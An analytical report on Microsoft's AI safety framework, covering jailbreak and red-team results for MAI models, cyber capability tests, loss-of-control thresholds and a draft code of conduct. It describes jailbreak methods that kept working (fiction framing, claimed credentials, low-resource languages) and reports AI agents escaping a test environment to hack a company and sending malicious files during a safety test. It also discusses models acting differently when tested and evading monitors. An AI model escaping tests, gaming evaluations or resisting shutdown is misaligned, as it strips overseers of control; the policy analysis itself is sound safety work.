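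## What has Microsoft published about the risks of its own models?

As far as public documents show, Microsoft has not published a risk rating for any of the MAI models it trained in 2026. In the framework, Microsoft promises to publish a rating for models the framework covers, along with information about their capabilities, limitations and evaluations. The company has released much other safety evidence, but most of it concerns whether the models refuse harmful requests.

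A rating could be missing because the model fell outside the framework, because Microsoft rated it and kept the result private, or because Microsoft never tested it for the tracked capabilities. Only keeping a released model's rating private would clearly conflict with the promise to publish. Microsoft rates a covered model only if the first screening finds frontier capabilities, so even a covered model can properly go without a rating.

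### Safety tests on MAI-Thinking-1

Before releasing MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026, Microsoft AI tested whether it answered dangerous requests or refused harmless ones. On harmless prompts, an automated judge flagged refusals, hedging and needlessly partial answers. On sensitive prompts, the judge scored the safety of each response from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 passed.

The prompts covered eight kinds of harm, including CBRN weapons, cyber harm and self-harm. Microsoft AI reports that its model performed better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of them, with one of the largest gains on CBRN weapons. But Microsoft AI counted a category as better if the model was safer "and/or" more helpful. Read literally, that could include one where it was more helpful but less safe.

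The team also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. It turned about 2,500 harmful scenarios into roughly 9,500 jailbreak prompts of three kinds. Some made a single change to the request, such as putting it inside a template. Others combined several changes or used another language. The rest were adaptive attacks, which searched for wording that worked or continued over several turns of conversation. This table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

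| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single change | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Combined changes | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Adaptive | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 resisted attacks about as well as its rivals. The rivals' results include the effect of safety filters that their providers run alongside the models, so Microsoft's model may have matched them with less protection. Still, more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks worked. If the model did have a dangerous ability, its refusals alone would be a weak safeguard.

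### Red teaming

Microsoft AI's own red teamers tested successive versions of the model in 15 rounds, covering more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories. In each scenario, testers had a goal and 5 to 10 turns of conversation to reach it, since a model that refuses at first may comply later. Presenting a request as fiction and claiming professional credentials were among the methods that kept working.

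The developers used the successful attacks to improve the training data. Across the highest-priority categories, attack success fell by about 22% between the version before these fixes and the final candidate. Jailbreak success fell by about 44% and child safety failures by about 30%. These are relative reductions, and Microsoft AI does not give the starting rates alongside them, so the 44% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 28% or from 5% to 2.8%.

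The internal testers worked mainly in English and did not test agentic tool use, in which a model acts through other software. The lack of agentic testing is a significant gap because Microsoft recommends the model for editing files, running tests and fixing bugs. It matters most for cyber operations and autonomy.

Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors then tested the model independently of its developers. They focused on areas where fixed benchmarks are weakest, including cyber misuse and mental health. The model was vulnerable to an automated attack that keeps refining its prompts. It also complied in six languages, including Yoruba and Khmer, with requests that it reliably refused in English. Microsoft AI added training data to address both problems. It reports a large improvement against the automated attack and a partial improvement in the six languages.

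This round was not fully independent, because the AI Red Team is part of Microsoft. In its account of the testing, Microsoft AI does not name the outside vendors or give success rates for their attacks.

### Why MAI-Thinking-1 has no rating

All these tests measure how the model responds to harmful requests. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to would pass them, and so would a model that can't explain it. The framework's deeper capability assessment is meant to distinguish between the two.

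Microsoft AI did not report an assessment of this kind for MAI-Thinking-1. It wrote that structured dangerous-capability and uplift evaluations were "out of scope for this release". The framework's CBRN and cyber thresholds depend on uplift, the extra help a model gives. The evaluation and red-teaming sections of the technical report do not mention the framework or give a risk level.

"Out of scope for this release" most naturally means that Microsoft AI did not run the tests, though it could mean that it ran them and left them out of the publication. It probably had no duty to run them, because the model's training compute was probably below the EU threshold.

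Microsoft may have screened the model anyway and found nothing that called for closer study. Human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 49% to 45%, and they preferred the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%. A model at that level was unlikely to stand out on general benchmarks. It is therefore more likely that the model was outside the framework and was not tested for the tracked capabilities. There is no sign that Microsoft rated it privately.

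### The model card for MAI-Thinking-1

A customer would most naturally look for a risk rating in the model card, a short document that describes a model and its proper uses. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains no rating and does not mention the framework. For safety evaluations, it refers readers to the technical report, which also omits the uplift tests. The card also says that Microsoft built the model according to "Humanist Superintelligence principles".

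Six fields of the card contain only the statement "the provider has not supplied this information". They cover training time, output formats, supported languages, additional assets, the acceptable use policy and the public summary of training data. The wording is odd because Microsoft is the provider. Of these omissions, the acceptable use policy matters most for safety, since customers need to know which uses Microsoft prohibits.

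At this stage, Microsoft offered the model only as a private preview on its Azure cloud service, and customers had to request early access. Limiting access reduces the harm an undiscovered ability could do, but it does not make the card more useful to the customers who got access.

Microsoft has published more of these details for later models. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released in August, gives the training dates and links to a summary of the training data.

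### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Microsoft provided much more evidence about dangerous abilities in July, when it introduced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports that this was the first security model Microsoft had trained in-house. The model works inside MDASH, a Microsoft system in which several AI models look for flaws in software and help fix them.

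Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes an assessment in four parts:

1. The AI Red Team ran benchmarks for abilities such as writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure and carrying out long tasks. It did this on an isolated network with no internet access.
2. An automated system attacked the model's safeguards, drawing on more than a million jailbreak conversations.
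3. Microsoft's security experts tried to draw out the model's abilities by hand and tested it in realistic security work. They also looked at whether someone could combine several harmless-looking outputs into a serious attack.
4. An outside firm or expert, whom Microsoft does not name, made a separate assessment and reported no critical-severity findings.

Microsoft calls the benchmarks in the first part "leading indicators of cyber capability". The framework uses a similar term, "leading indicator assessment", for a screening based on general abilities such as scientific reasoning. The benchmarks test directly for malware and attacks, which is closer to the framework's deeper capability assessment. Microsoft therefore seems to have done much of the work needed for a cyber rating without publishing a rating or mentioning the framework.

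The outside assessor's conclusion is not a substitute for a rating under the framework. "Critical severity" usually describes how serious a particular flaw is, while the framework's critical rating describes what a model enables people to do. The conclusion also does not rule out high-severity findings.

According to the card, when Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the system's score on CyberGym, a test involving real software flaws, rose from 88.4% to 95.95%. On its own, the model scored 31.4% on a test of attacking flawed web applications. It scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

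The zeros are reassuring, but the model may have scored zero either because it was unable to attack or because it refused to. Microsoft ran these benchmarks on the release version, which it had already trained to avoid offensive tasks. Only a test designed to overcome refusals could distinguish the two explanations. The AI Red Team tried to draw out hidden abilities, but Microsoft has not published the team's scores.

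The framework almost certainly did not require any of this testing. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has 5 billion active parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb its training would have reached the EU threshold only after about 333 trillion tokens, ten times as many as MAI-Base-1 used. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) traces the model back to MAI-Thinking-1 through a coding model. Even if all the estimated computing for MAI-Base-1 were included, the later models would have needed another 100 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

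Microsoft thus tested a small model for a tracked capability because of the model's intended use, though the framework's scope rule does not require testing on that basis. It disclosed its methods and some results, but no overall judgement of the risk.

The July card is also closer than the June documents to what the framework promises for covered models:

| Information promised for covered models | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
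|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmarks and human comparisons | Benchmarks, alone and inside MDASH |
| Limitations | Gaps in testing described in the technical report, but no section on limitations in the card | May perform less well outside English and may write incorrect code |
| Relevant evaluations | Refusals, jailbreaks and red teaming, but no uplift tests | Four-part cyber assessment, with some scores |
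| Prohibited uses | Acceptable use policy not supplied | Anything except defensive work inside MDASH |
| Risk classification | None known | None |

Microsoft limited access to MDASH customers it had reviewed and approved. It also trained the model to forget material that could help with weapons or other harm unrelated to cyber defence. Within MDASH, the model's code runs in closed environments without internet access, and customers can control and audit who uses it, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*. These controls would make misuse difficult even if the model were more capable than its published scores suggest.

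### MAI Cyber 2 Flash

The case for publishing a rating became stronger on 17 November 2026, when Microsoft announced MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Microsoft AI claimed that the model beats GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates critical for cybersecurity, at less than 2% of the cost per task.

The details make Microsoft's claim about Astra less dramatic. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) summarises Microsoft's results on the benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find real flaws in software. Microsoft's model succeeded on 92.3% of tasks, against 91.5% for a larger rival that used half the reasoning budget. TrustList does not name the rival, but the benchmark and cost comparison match those in Microsoft's claim.

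Microsoft sensibly left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data. On the remaining 813, the lead of 0.8 percentage points is six or seven tasks. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The result is better described as a tie with a rival that was not using its full reasoning budget.

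The difference in cost comes mostly from the prices. Microsoft's model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a hundredth of the rival's list prices, so it would cost 1% as much if both models used the same number of tokens. The low price affects the risk from misuse because, at 2% of the cost, an attacker with access could make 50 attempts for the price of one with the rival's model.

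Finding flaws is also only one part of a cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a broader test on Zero Energy, a simulated network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards switched off, Astra broke in without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

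Microsoft has published nothing showing that MAI Cyber 2 Flash could do the same. Its predecessor helped MDASH get an excellent score for work on flaws but scored zero on ExploitGym by itself, which is a reason not to assume that the new model could. The new model does have some offensive ability. Microsoft reports that it scored 40.4% on WebExploitBench, a different test, compared with 38.4% for another company's security model. The framework's high threshold for cyber operations depends on whether a model would give an unskilled person "meaningful uplift" in a destructive attack, and these scores do not show that.

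### Was MAI Cyber 2 Flash rated?

Microsoft does not appear to have published a rating for the model under the framework, possibly because the model was too small to need one. Its name and price suggest that it is small, like its predecessor, and if so its training compute was probably well below the EU threshold. But they don't prove that it is small, because Microsoft can sell a large model cheaply.

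Microsoft may also have assessed the model and kept the result private. The least likely explanation is that nobody tested it for dangerous cyber abilities, since Microsoft put the weaker first version through four kinds of testing. Most plausibly, the framework did not apply and Microsoft tested the model anyway, as it had in July. This is an inference from the company's past behaviour, not from a published assessment of the new model.

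Timing could also explain why Microsoft hasn't published more. MAI Cyber 2 Flash is due to reach MDASH customers in mid-December 2026. Microsoft could publish more by then, or later, since the framework sets no deadline.

Microsoft will offer the model only inside its own security products, not through a general API. In MDASH, the model will automatically replace the existing one for eligible customers who use Microsoft's models. Unless Microsoft reviews those customers again, its approval of them for a weaker model will carry over to a stronger one.

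There is a reasonable case for publishing little about such a model, since detailed test results could show attackers where it is useful, but a risk level reveals far less. OpenAI published a risk level for its own restricted security model 12 days earlier. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a version of Astra trained for security work and links to a system card, a longer document about the model's risks and testing. OpenAI rated the model critical, up from high for its previous cyber model, and at first offered it only to selected approved customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

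OpenAI's model may well be more dangerous than Microsoft's. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, while MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero, though the companies may have run the test differently. If Microsoft's new model warrants only a medium rating, publishing that rating would do the company little harm and would reassure its customers.

### MAI-Base-2 and the new coding models

The other six models that Microsoft announced on 17 November included an image generator and two coding models, MAI Code 2 and a smaller Flash version. The coding models matter more for the framework, because software engineering is part of both its first screening and its autonomy thresholds. They are also much easier to obtain than the cyber model. Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that both were generally available on GitHub, Microsoft's service for software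 developers.

Microsoft AI says the coding quality of MAI Code 2 is 98% that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96% that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model this close to two leading competitors might do the vast majority of coding at expert level, which would mean a high autonomy rating, but Microsoft does not appear to have published a rating for it.

Whether Microsoft had to screen MAI Code 2 may depend on which base model the company used. A coding model built on MAI-Base-2 would carry over that model's training compute, which almost certainly exceeded the EU threshold, but one built on an earlier base model might be exempt. Even if the framework applied, the screening might not have led to a rating. By Microsoft's figures, MAI Code 2 performs slightly worse than its best rivals, so it would probably not have met the 2025 definition of frontier capabilities, and the 2026 text does not define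 them. The public evidence does not favour any of the three explanations for this model.

If Microsoft intends to offer MAI-Base-2 in the EU, its framework required it to screen the model during pre-training and again when pre-training ended. In that case, assuming Microsoft followed the framework, it has screening results that it has not published. This does not break a promise, because the framework does not require Microsoft to publish screening results, and the model was still in post-training in October.

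Microsoft has disclosed one figure about MAI-Base-2 in a discussion of safety. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that leading laboratories report how well their models predict text and agree on limits that no model should pass until safety monitoring catches up. Faisal reports that Microsoft was the first laboratory to respond, when Suleyman gave MAI-Base-2's score of 0.819. GPT-4, which Microsoft is said to have tested in India in 2022, did much worse, scoring about 0.91 (lower is better).

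The score gives outsiders a rough idea of the model's general ability, much as the framework's first screening is meant to do for Microsoft. It cannot show whether the model would help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. To show that, Microsoft would have to publish the results of a deeper capability assessment, which it has promised to do. If the screening finds frontier capabilities, a product built on MAI-Base-2 and sold in Europe would be the first clear test of that promise.

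## Are the framework's thresholds enough for a company building superintelligence?

Microsoft's thresholds suit the dangers of today's models better than the dangers of the superintelligence it wants to build. The company tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it has not decided how much of either risk it would accept. A model gets the highest rating for AI research ability only if it can automate that research completely.

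### What Microsoft means by humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes AGI as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond it. He wants Microsoft's version to be narrower, with "problem-oriented" systems that mostly specialise in one field and work within limits, without much autonomy. His examples are a personal AI companion for everyone who wants one, medical superintelligence, and AI that helps to produce cheap clean energy. He expects medical superintelligence within a few years. He writes that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has already solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while human doctors reach about 20% at best.

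Suleyman argues that specialised systems would be easier to align and contain than one built to beat people at everything. His argument is plausible for loss of control, since a diagnostic tool that cannot act by itself has few ways to escape supervision. Specialisation helps less with misuse, because a medical model can explain how a pathogen spreads without any autonomy. Some of Microsoft's recent models are also not narrow. MAI-Base-2 is a general base model, and MAI Code 2 writes software, which is very useful for building more AI.

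He acknowledges that a superintelligence could keep improving itself, so people would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity". He says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer about how to guarantee its safety. In November 2026, he again warned about AI that improves AI.

Suleyman's promises have been firm. When Microsoft announced its superintelligence team, it said it would put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reports that a month later he pledged Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us". In June 2026 he called putting humanity first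 the "core philosophy" of the company's superintelligence work, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*.

To keep the December pledge, Microsoft has to recognise such a system while still developing it. A threshold for loss of control would specify in advance the evidence needed to identify one.

### Two risks without levels

The framework has no such threshold. Its appendix has a table of risk levels for each of the three older tracked capabilities, but only a short passage each on loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft says it is "researching approaches" to testing models for these risks before deployment and to setting "risk acceptance criteria", the conditions under which it would tolerate a risk.

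The release rule is hard to apply because it requires a model to be rated low or medium for every capability after safeguards, and Microsoft has published no scale for two of the five. Read strictly, the rule would block any model that reached the deeper assessment. Microsoft presumably doesn't intend that, so its staff must either judge the two risks case by case or leave them out of the ratings, and outsiders can't tell which.

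A first threshold for loss of control could be simple. Microsoft could rate a model high if testers found that it could complete a forbidden task without ordinary monitoring detecting it, and critical if it could also stop staff from shutting it down. Such tests would be imperfect, but they would let the company compare each model with the last.

Milder forms of the danger have already occurred. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped a controlled testing environment in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that an AI agent had sent malicious files to real people during a safety test. Neither incident involved a Microsoft model, and both fell well short of a system that nobody can shut down, but they show that a model can get past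 its intended limits during testing.

Harmful manipulation is harder to define, as Microsoft itself says, because ordinary persuasion is often harmless and the effect depends on the product. Microsoft prohibits customers from using its AI services to manipulate people intentionally, but this doesn't cover a model that learned during training to flatter or pressure people because doing so kept them talking.

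Suleyman's plan for a companion makes this omission more serious. He wants companions to adapt to each person's life and push back in that person's interests, which requires them to influence people who may confide in them every day. If a companion with 100 million users talked one in 200 into a harmful belief, it would affect 500,000 people, though a test with 100 volunteers might well find no one affected. A useful threshold would account for both the effect on each user and the number of users, but Microsoft defines the risk as distorting behaviour or beliefs "at scale", without a figure for either.

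Researchers have no settled way to test for either risk, so Microsoft can fairly argue that admitting the work is unfinished is better than inventing a table. But the company set no date for finishing the work. It has to discuss improvements to the framework at least once a year, so the next discussion is due by February 2027.

The EU's code of practice, which Microsoft signed, also weakens this defence. It asks developers to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, or other acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Microsoft may have written such criteria for the regulator without publishing them. If it hasn't written them, it will need to for any model the code covers.

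### Between several days of work and full automation

The framework sets risk levels for advanced autonomy, but it measures the critical level differently from the lower ones. Up to the high level, Microsoft mainly considers how long a task a model can complete, and a task that takes "multiple days" of human labour is enough for a high rating. A model is rated critical when it can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" at a fraction of the human cost and greatly accelerate research.

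A great deal can happen between those two levels. Suppose a model takes over a share p of a laboratory's research work and does that part s times as fast as people. If the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). The table assumes that s is 10 and that the laboratory has enough computing power to keep up.

| Share of research automated | Speed of research compared with before | Highest rating on a literal reading |
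|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | High |
| 80% | 3.6 times | High |
| 90% | 5.3 times | High |
| 99% | 9.2 times | High |
| 100% | 10 times | Critical, if it is also much cheaper than people |

Microsoft gives no guidance on how close to full automation is close enough. A sensible assessor might treat 99% as full automation. At 90%, people would still be doing a tenth of the work, but the laboratory would be completing five years of research in one year.

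The gap has little effect on whether Microsoft can release the model, since both high and critical ratings require further review and safeguards. It matters more for security, because only critical models get the strongest protection. A model that made research five times faster would be a tempting target for a foreign intelligence service, yet Microsoft would only have to meet the lower security standard, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders.

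The scale also has no level above critical, so a model that could barely automate AI research would have the same rating as the superintelligence it might help build. Microsoft says the framework covers capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term and leaves more speculative ones to research. That is a reasonable limit for a general safety policy, but Suleyman expects the first superintelligence, in medicine, within a few years.

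The release rule is stricter than it may look, because a released model must be rated medium or lower for autonomy. That limit fits Suleyman's wish for "real restrictions on autonomy" better than it fits the commercial demand for agents that work for days.

### Models used only inside Microsoft

A company with a model that can do AI research has good reason to use it internally before selling it. Its researchers would gain a lead over their rivals, and nobody outside the company would need to know. It is unclear how far the framework covers this internal use, because it ties most of its requirements to "deployment" without defining the word.

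If deployment means only offering a model to customers, Microsoft's researchers could use a model rated critical to design its successor before the safeguards were ready. If deployment also includes internal use, the model would first need the same approval as a commercial release. The definition of loss of control is ambiguous in the same way, because it covers a model that people can no longer control "when deployed", which might exclude one that evades supervision during training.

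The framework places some limits on internal work, including the screening during pre-training and the promise to pause development. But it does not clearly require Microsoft to finish the safeguards before staff start using the model. Even the security rules allow for this use. One of Microsoft's examples for high-risk models is limiting access to the weights of the most capable ones, with exceptions for safety and security teams and for "core research".

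Microsoft could fix much of this with one sentence stating that large-scale use by its own researchers counts as deployment.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already written

Other developers had written thresholds for some of these dangers before Microsoft revised its framework. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve published policies, including Microsoft's, in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first common element it lists is capability thresholds.

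Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) are especially relevant among the listed policies. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in 2026, and OpenAI issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May of that year. The table therefore shows what Microsoft could have drawn on in February 2026, and rivals' current wording may differ.

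| Danger | Microsoft, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Tracked, with no levels | Exploratory levels based on whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control | No threshold for loss of control as a whole; related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, listed for research |
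| Harmful manipulation | Tracked, with no levels | One level, for a model that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm | Persuasion removed from the tracked categories |
| Automated AI research | High for tasks of several days or most expert coding; critical for full automation | One level for a substantial acceleration of AI progress, another for automating the work of any AI research team at Google | High for the equivalent of a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every researcher; critical for full automation or a fivefold acceleration lasting several months |

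Google DeepMind's levels are as qualitative as Microsoft's. Its term "substantially" is no more precise than Microsoft's "meaningful", and it called its approach to loss of control exploratory. But it had still described the kind of model that would concern it. Microsoft could have published a similar description and marked it as provisional.

OpenAI offered less of a precedent on manipulation, which Microsoft at least tracks. OpenAI was much more precise about AI research. If a model let it make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and the pace lasted for several months, the model would count as critical even if people still did some of the work. The example of 90% automation, with its 5.3-fold acceleration, would meet that threshold but still count as high under a literal reading of Microsoft's.

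Both rivals had also addressed internal use. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reached its AI research thresholds. OpenAI's framework covered some agents that only its staff used, and it required safeguards during development for models at its "critical" capability level. Microsoft had examples to follow on internal use as well as on loss of control, so the immaturity of the science doesn't explain why it left "deployment" undefined.

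### The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft took a different approach to keeping AI under control by writing rules for how its models should behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced a six-week public consultation, opening on 14 September, on a draft code of conduct for MAI models. The draft's "single overriding objective", as Tilo quotes it, is that people keep meaningful control over AI.

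According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a model should follow Microsoft's code of conduct first, then the policies of the company that built a product with it, then the user's preferences. Text from a website, a file or another AI system has no authority by default, so an instruction hidden in a web page should not redirect the model.

Under the draft, a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. When it works alone, it must have an agreed stopping condition, after which it may not continue or restart without new authorisation. If it can complete a task only by seriously breaking the code, it must fail the task. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that any AI systems to which a model delegates work must operate under limits at least as strict and also accept shutdown.

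Suppose someone asks a model to repair a company's software overnight and to stop at 6 a.m. At 5:55 the model finds that it needs another hour. Under the draft, it should stop on time and report that the work is unfinished. It should not start a second agent to continue after the deadline.

Microsoft trained none of the MAI models it released in 2026 under these rules. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company was not using the draft in training and planned to publish a revised version toward the end of the year to guide development from 2027. She also quotes Microsoft's view that recent hacking campaigns by AI agents show there is "no time to waste". Consulting the public before training on the code is sensible, but it means the current models were trained without it.

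### Can rules for behaviour replace thresholds?

Microsoft's framework defines loss of control as an ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". The draft code addresses the same danger but covers how models should behave rather than what they are able to do. Gibson reports that it forbids models to use deceptive, collusive or self-reinforcing mechanisms to evade oversight.

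The code has some advantages over the framework. It applies to every MAI model, including those trained with too little computing power to fall under the framework. Its rules apply wherever a model runs, which avoids the framework's ambiguity about internal use. Several of its rules are also specific enough to test. For example, Microsoft could run a model thousands of times, order it to stop at unexpected moments and count how often it carried on.

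Such a test can't rule out rare failures. If a model obeys every shutdown order in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, or 0.03% after 10,000 tests. If customers then interrupted agents a million times a day, up to about 300 failures a day would be consistent with the results. Most might be trivial, but Microsoft would need to decide whether that rate was acceptable, and the draft code sets no maximum failure rate.

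The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that recognises a test could obey every order there and disobey later. A developer has to test separately whether the model can understand its own situation and conceal its intentions before it can trust the model's good record.

A rule also does not help much once a thief has trained it out of a stolen model or a customer has found a jailbreak. In these cases, a capability threshold helps the developer judge how much harm the model could do without its rules, and therefore how well to protect it.

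Microsoft states in the draft code that the code does not replace safety, legal or governance processes. Hennis notes that the company calls it a "north star" and not a guarantee of how its models perform today. The code and the framework would work better together. Microsoft could turn the code's rule against resisting shutdown into an acceptance criterion for loss of control, with a required number of tests, a maximum failure rate, and a separate test of whether the model can deceive its monitors.

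### A model that does half of a laboratory's research

Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible and expects to revise the framework significantly as better methods appear. Critics such as Stelling and colleagues object that the terms are vague.

If Microsoft trains a model that can do half of the work in its AI laboratory ten times as fast as people, research there would go 1.8 times as fast, by the earlier formula.

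Under the framework, two versions of a model could receive different autonomy ratings even though they speed up the laboratory's work by the same amount. A version that takes on whole projects lasting several days and recovers from its own errors is rated high. One that does thousands of shorter jobs, such as setting up experiments and analysing results, but needs people to fix complex errors seems to be rated medium, unless it can also do the vast majority of coding at expert level. Microsoft could release this second version under its ordinary rules if it were rated medium for autonomy and not high in any other category.

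Flexibility could help here. An assessor who sees that short jobs add up to half the laboratory's work can decide that the description of a medium-risk model misses the danger and rate the model high-risk. Flexibility could also keep an assessor from rating a model too high. If researchers spend 80% of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments, automating half of the remaining work makes the laboratory only about 1.1 times as fast. A fixed rule based on the share of work automated would treat the two laboratories alike, even though the first has sped up much more.

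A threshold based on the measured speed of research can avoid that mistake. Microsoft could, for example, rate a model as high if it made research at least 1.5 times as fast over three months. The model would meet this threshold in the first laboratory but not in the second, regardless of the length of its tasks.

Measuring the speed of research would be difficult, though, because new chips and extra staff also make research faster, and researchers may disagree about what counts as equal progress. An estimate might be 1.8, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. The measurement would also come late. After three months at 1.8 times the old speed, the laboratory would have done more than five months' worth of research at the old speed. Microsoft would need earlier warning, for example from an experiment that randomly assigned research tasks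 to staff with and without the model.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* gives a further reason to measure. It argues that organisations using AI agents must be able to see what their systems are doing and intervene when necessary, "not just assess them before deployment". The same advice applies to a laboratory that uses its own models to build the next ones. Watching its current models would achieve little unless the laboratory had decided which results would make it intervene.

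The critics have the stronger argument about this model, because qualitative descriptions alone could lead to a medium or a high rating for reasons that have little to do with the danger. But Microsoft could address this without giving up judgement. It could keep its descriptions, add a level between several days of work and full automation that is based on research speed, and treat a model as having reached the threshold whenever the plausible range of the estimate includes it. This model's range is 1.2 to 2.6, so with a threshold of 1.5 it would be rated high, and Microsoft would have to add safeguards before releasing it.

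## Who can stop a Microsoft model?

Microsoft's Executive Officers, a group of senior executives it has not named, can refuse to release a model. They or their delegates make the final decision under the framework. The board of directors could overrule them, as any company's board could, but Microsoft has published no procedure for doing so. It also has not said who can halt a training run.

### From the test results to the decision

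The staff who assess a model send their results to the Executive Officers and recommend releasing it if they think it is ready. The officers approve or refuse the release. They are also responsible for judging whether the staff acted in good faith, meaning that the staff honestly tried to find out everything the model could do and to reduce the risks.

This second duty is useful because the officers see a file and may never see the model at work. Suppose the testers had two weeks but stopped trying to draw out a dangerous ability after three days because a launch date was close. Their scores might look reassuring against the thresholds, so to discover the problem an officer would need to ask how they had spent the time. The officer would have to ask those same staff, though, because the framework does not provide for a separate team to check the file first.

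The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them, but has no stated part in the decision on a particular model. Internal audit and the board oversee the framework under the company's ordinary governance procedures. Employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. A report could alert someone with the power to act, but it does not delay a release by itself.

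### The people in these roles

In its September 2026 transparency report, Microsoft identifies Natasha Crampton as its Chief Responsible AI Officer. President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott still lead the Responsible AI Council. The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, and its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business.

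Smith and Scott are the most likely Executive Officers, because the framework describes the officers as the people responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme. Microsoft has not confirmed this. The council probably doesn't decide on releases, because it meets four times a year and waiting for a meeting would delay most launches.

Delegates may make many of the decisions. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. Very few of these would have been frontier models, so senior executives could easily decide on the frontier models themselves. But the framework lets them delegate any decision and sets no minimum rank for a delegate.

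The release of MAI-Thinking-1 shows how little outsiders learn about who approves a Microsoft model. Microsoft opened a public preview in August 2026, after a private one. The model's transparency report describes the risks that the development teams measured, but does not identify who approved either preview.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Ali Farhadi, who leads its superintelligence team, have no published role in the decision. When Microsoft hired Suleyman, chief executive Satya Nadella announced that Suleyman would report directly to him. The leaders of Microsoft's corporate responsibility work report to Smith, who also reports to Nadella, according to Microsoft's *Reporting governance and approach*. If Crampton is one of those leaders, she does not report to Suleyman, which gives her some independence from the people who build the models. A serious dispute between the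 two sides would then go to Nadella, who is also responsible for the success of Microsoft's AI business.

The separation is less clear for Scott, whose full title includes executive vice president of AI. Suleyman is probably not an Executive Officer in the framework's sense, because his job is to build models rather than run the governance programme. But the separation could still fail, because no published rule stops the officers from delegating to him, Farhadi or someone who works for them. Microsoft could fix this by barring anyone who manages a model's developers from approving its release.

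The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee handles responsible AI for Microsoft's board. Under its charter, it helps the board oversee the company's policies and the related risks. It divides its time between AI and environmental sustainability, privacy, digital safety, competition law, trade and national security. The part of the charter that Microsoft quotes does not mention any power to approve or block a release.

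Microsoft's *Board Committees* describes committee members as independent directors and lists Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, as this committee's chair. The list may be out of date because it still includes a director who was due to leave in December 2025.

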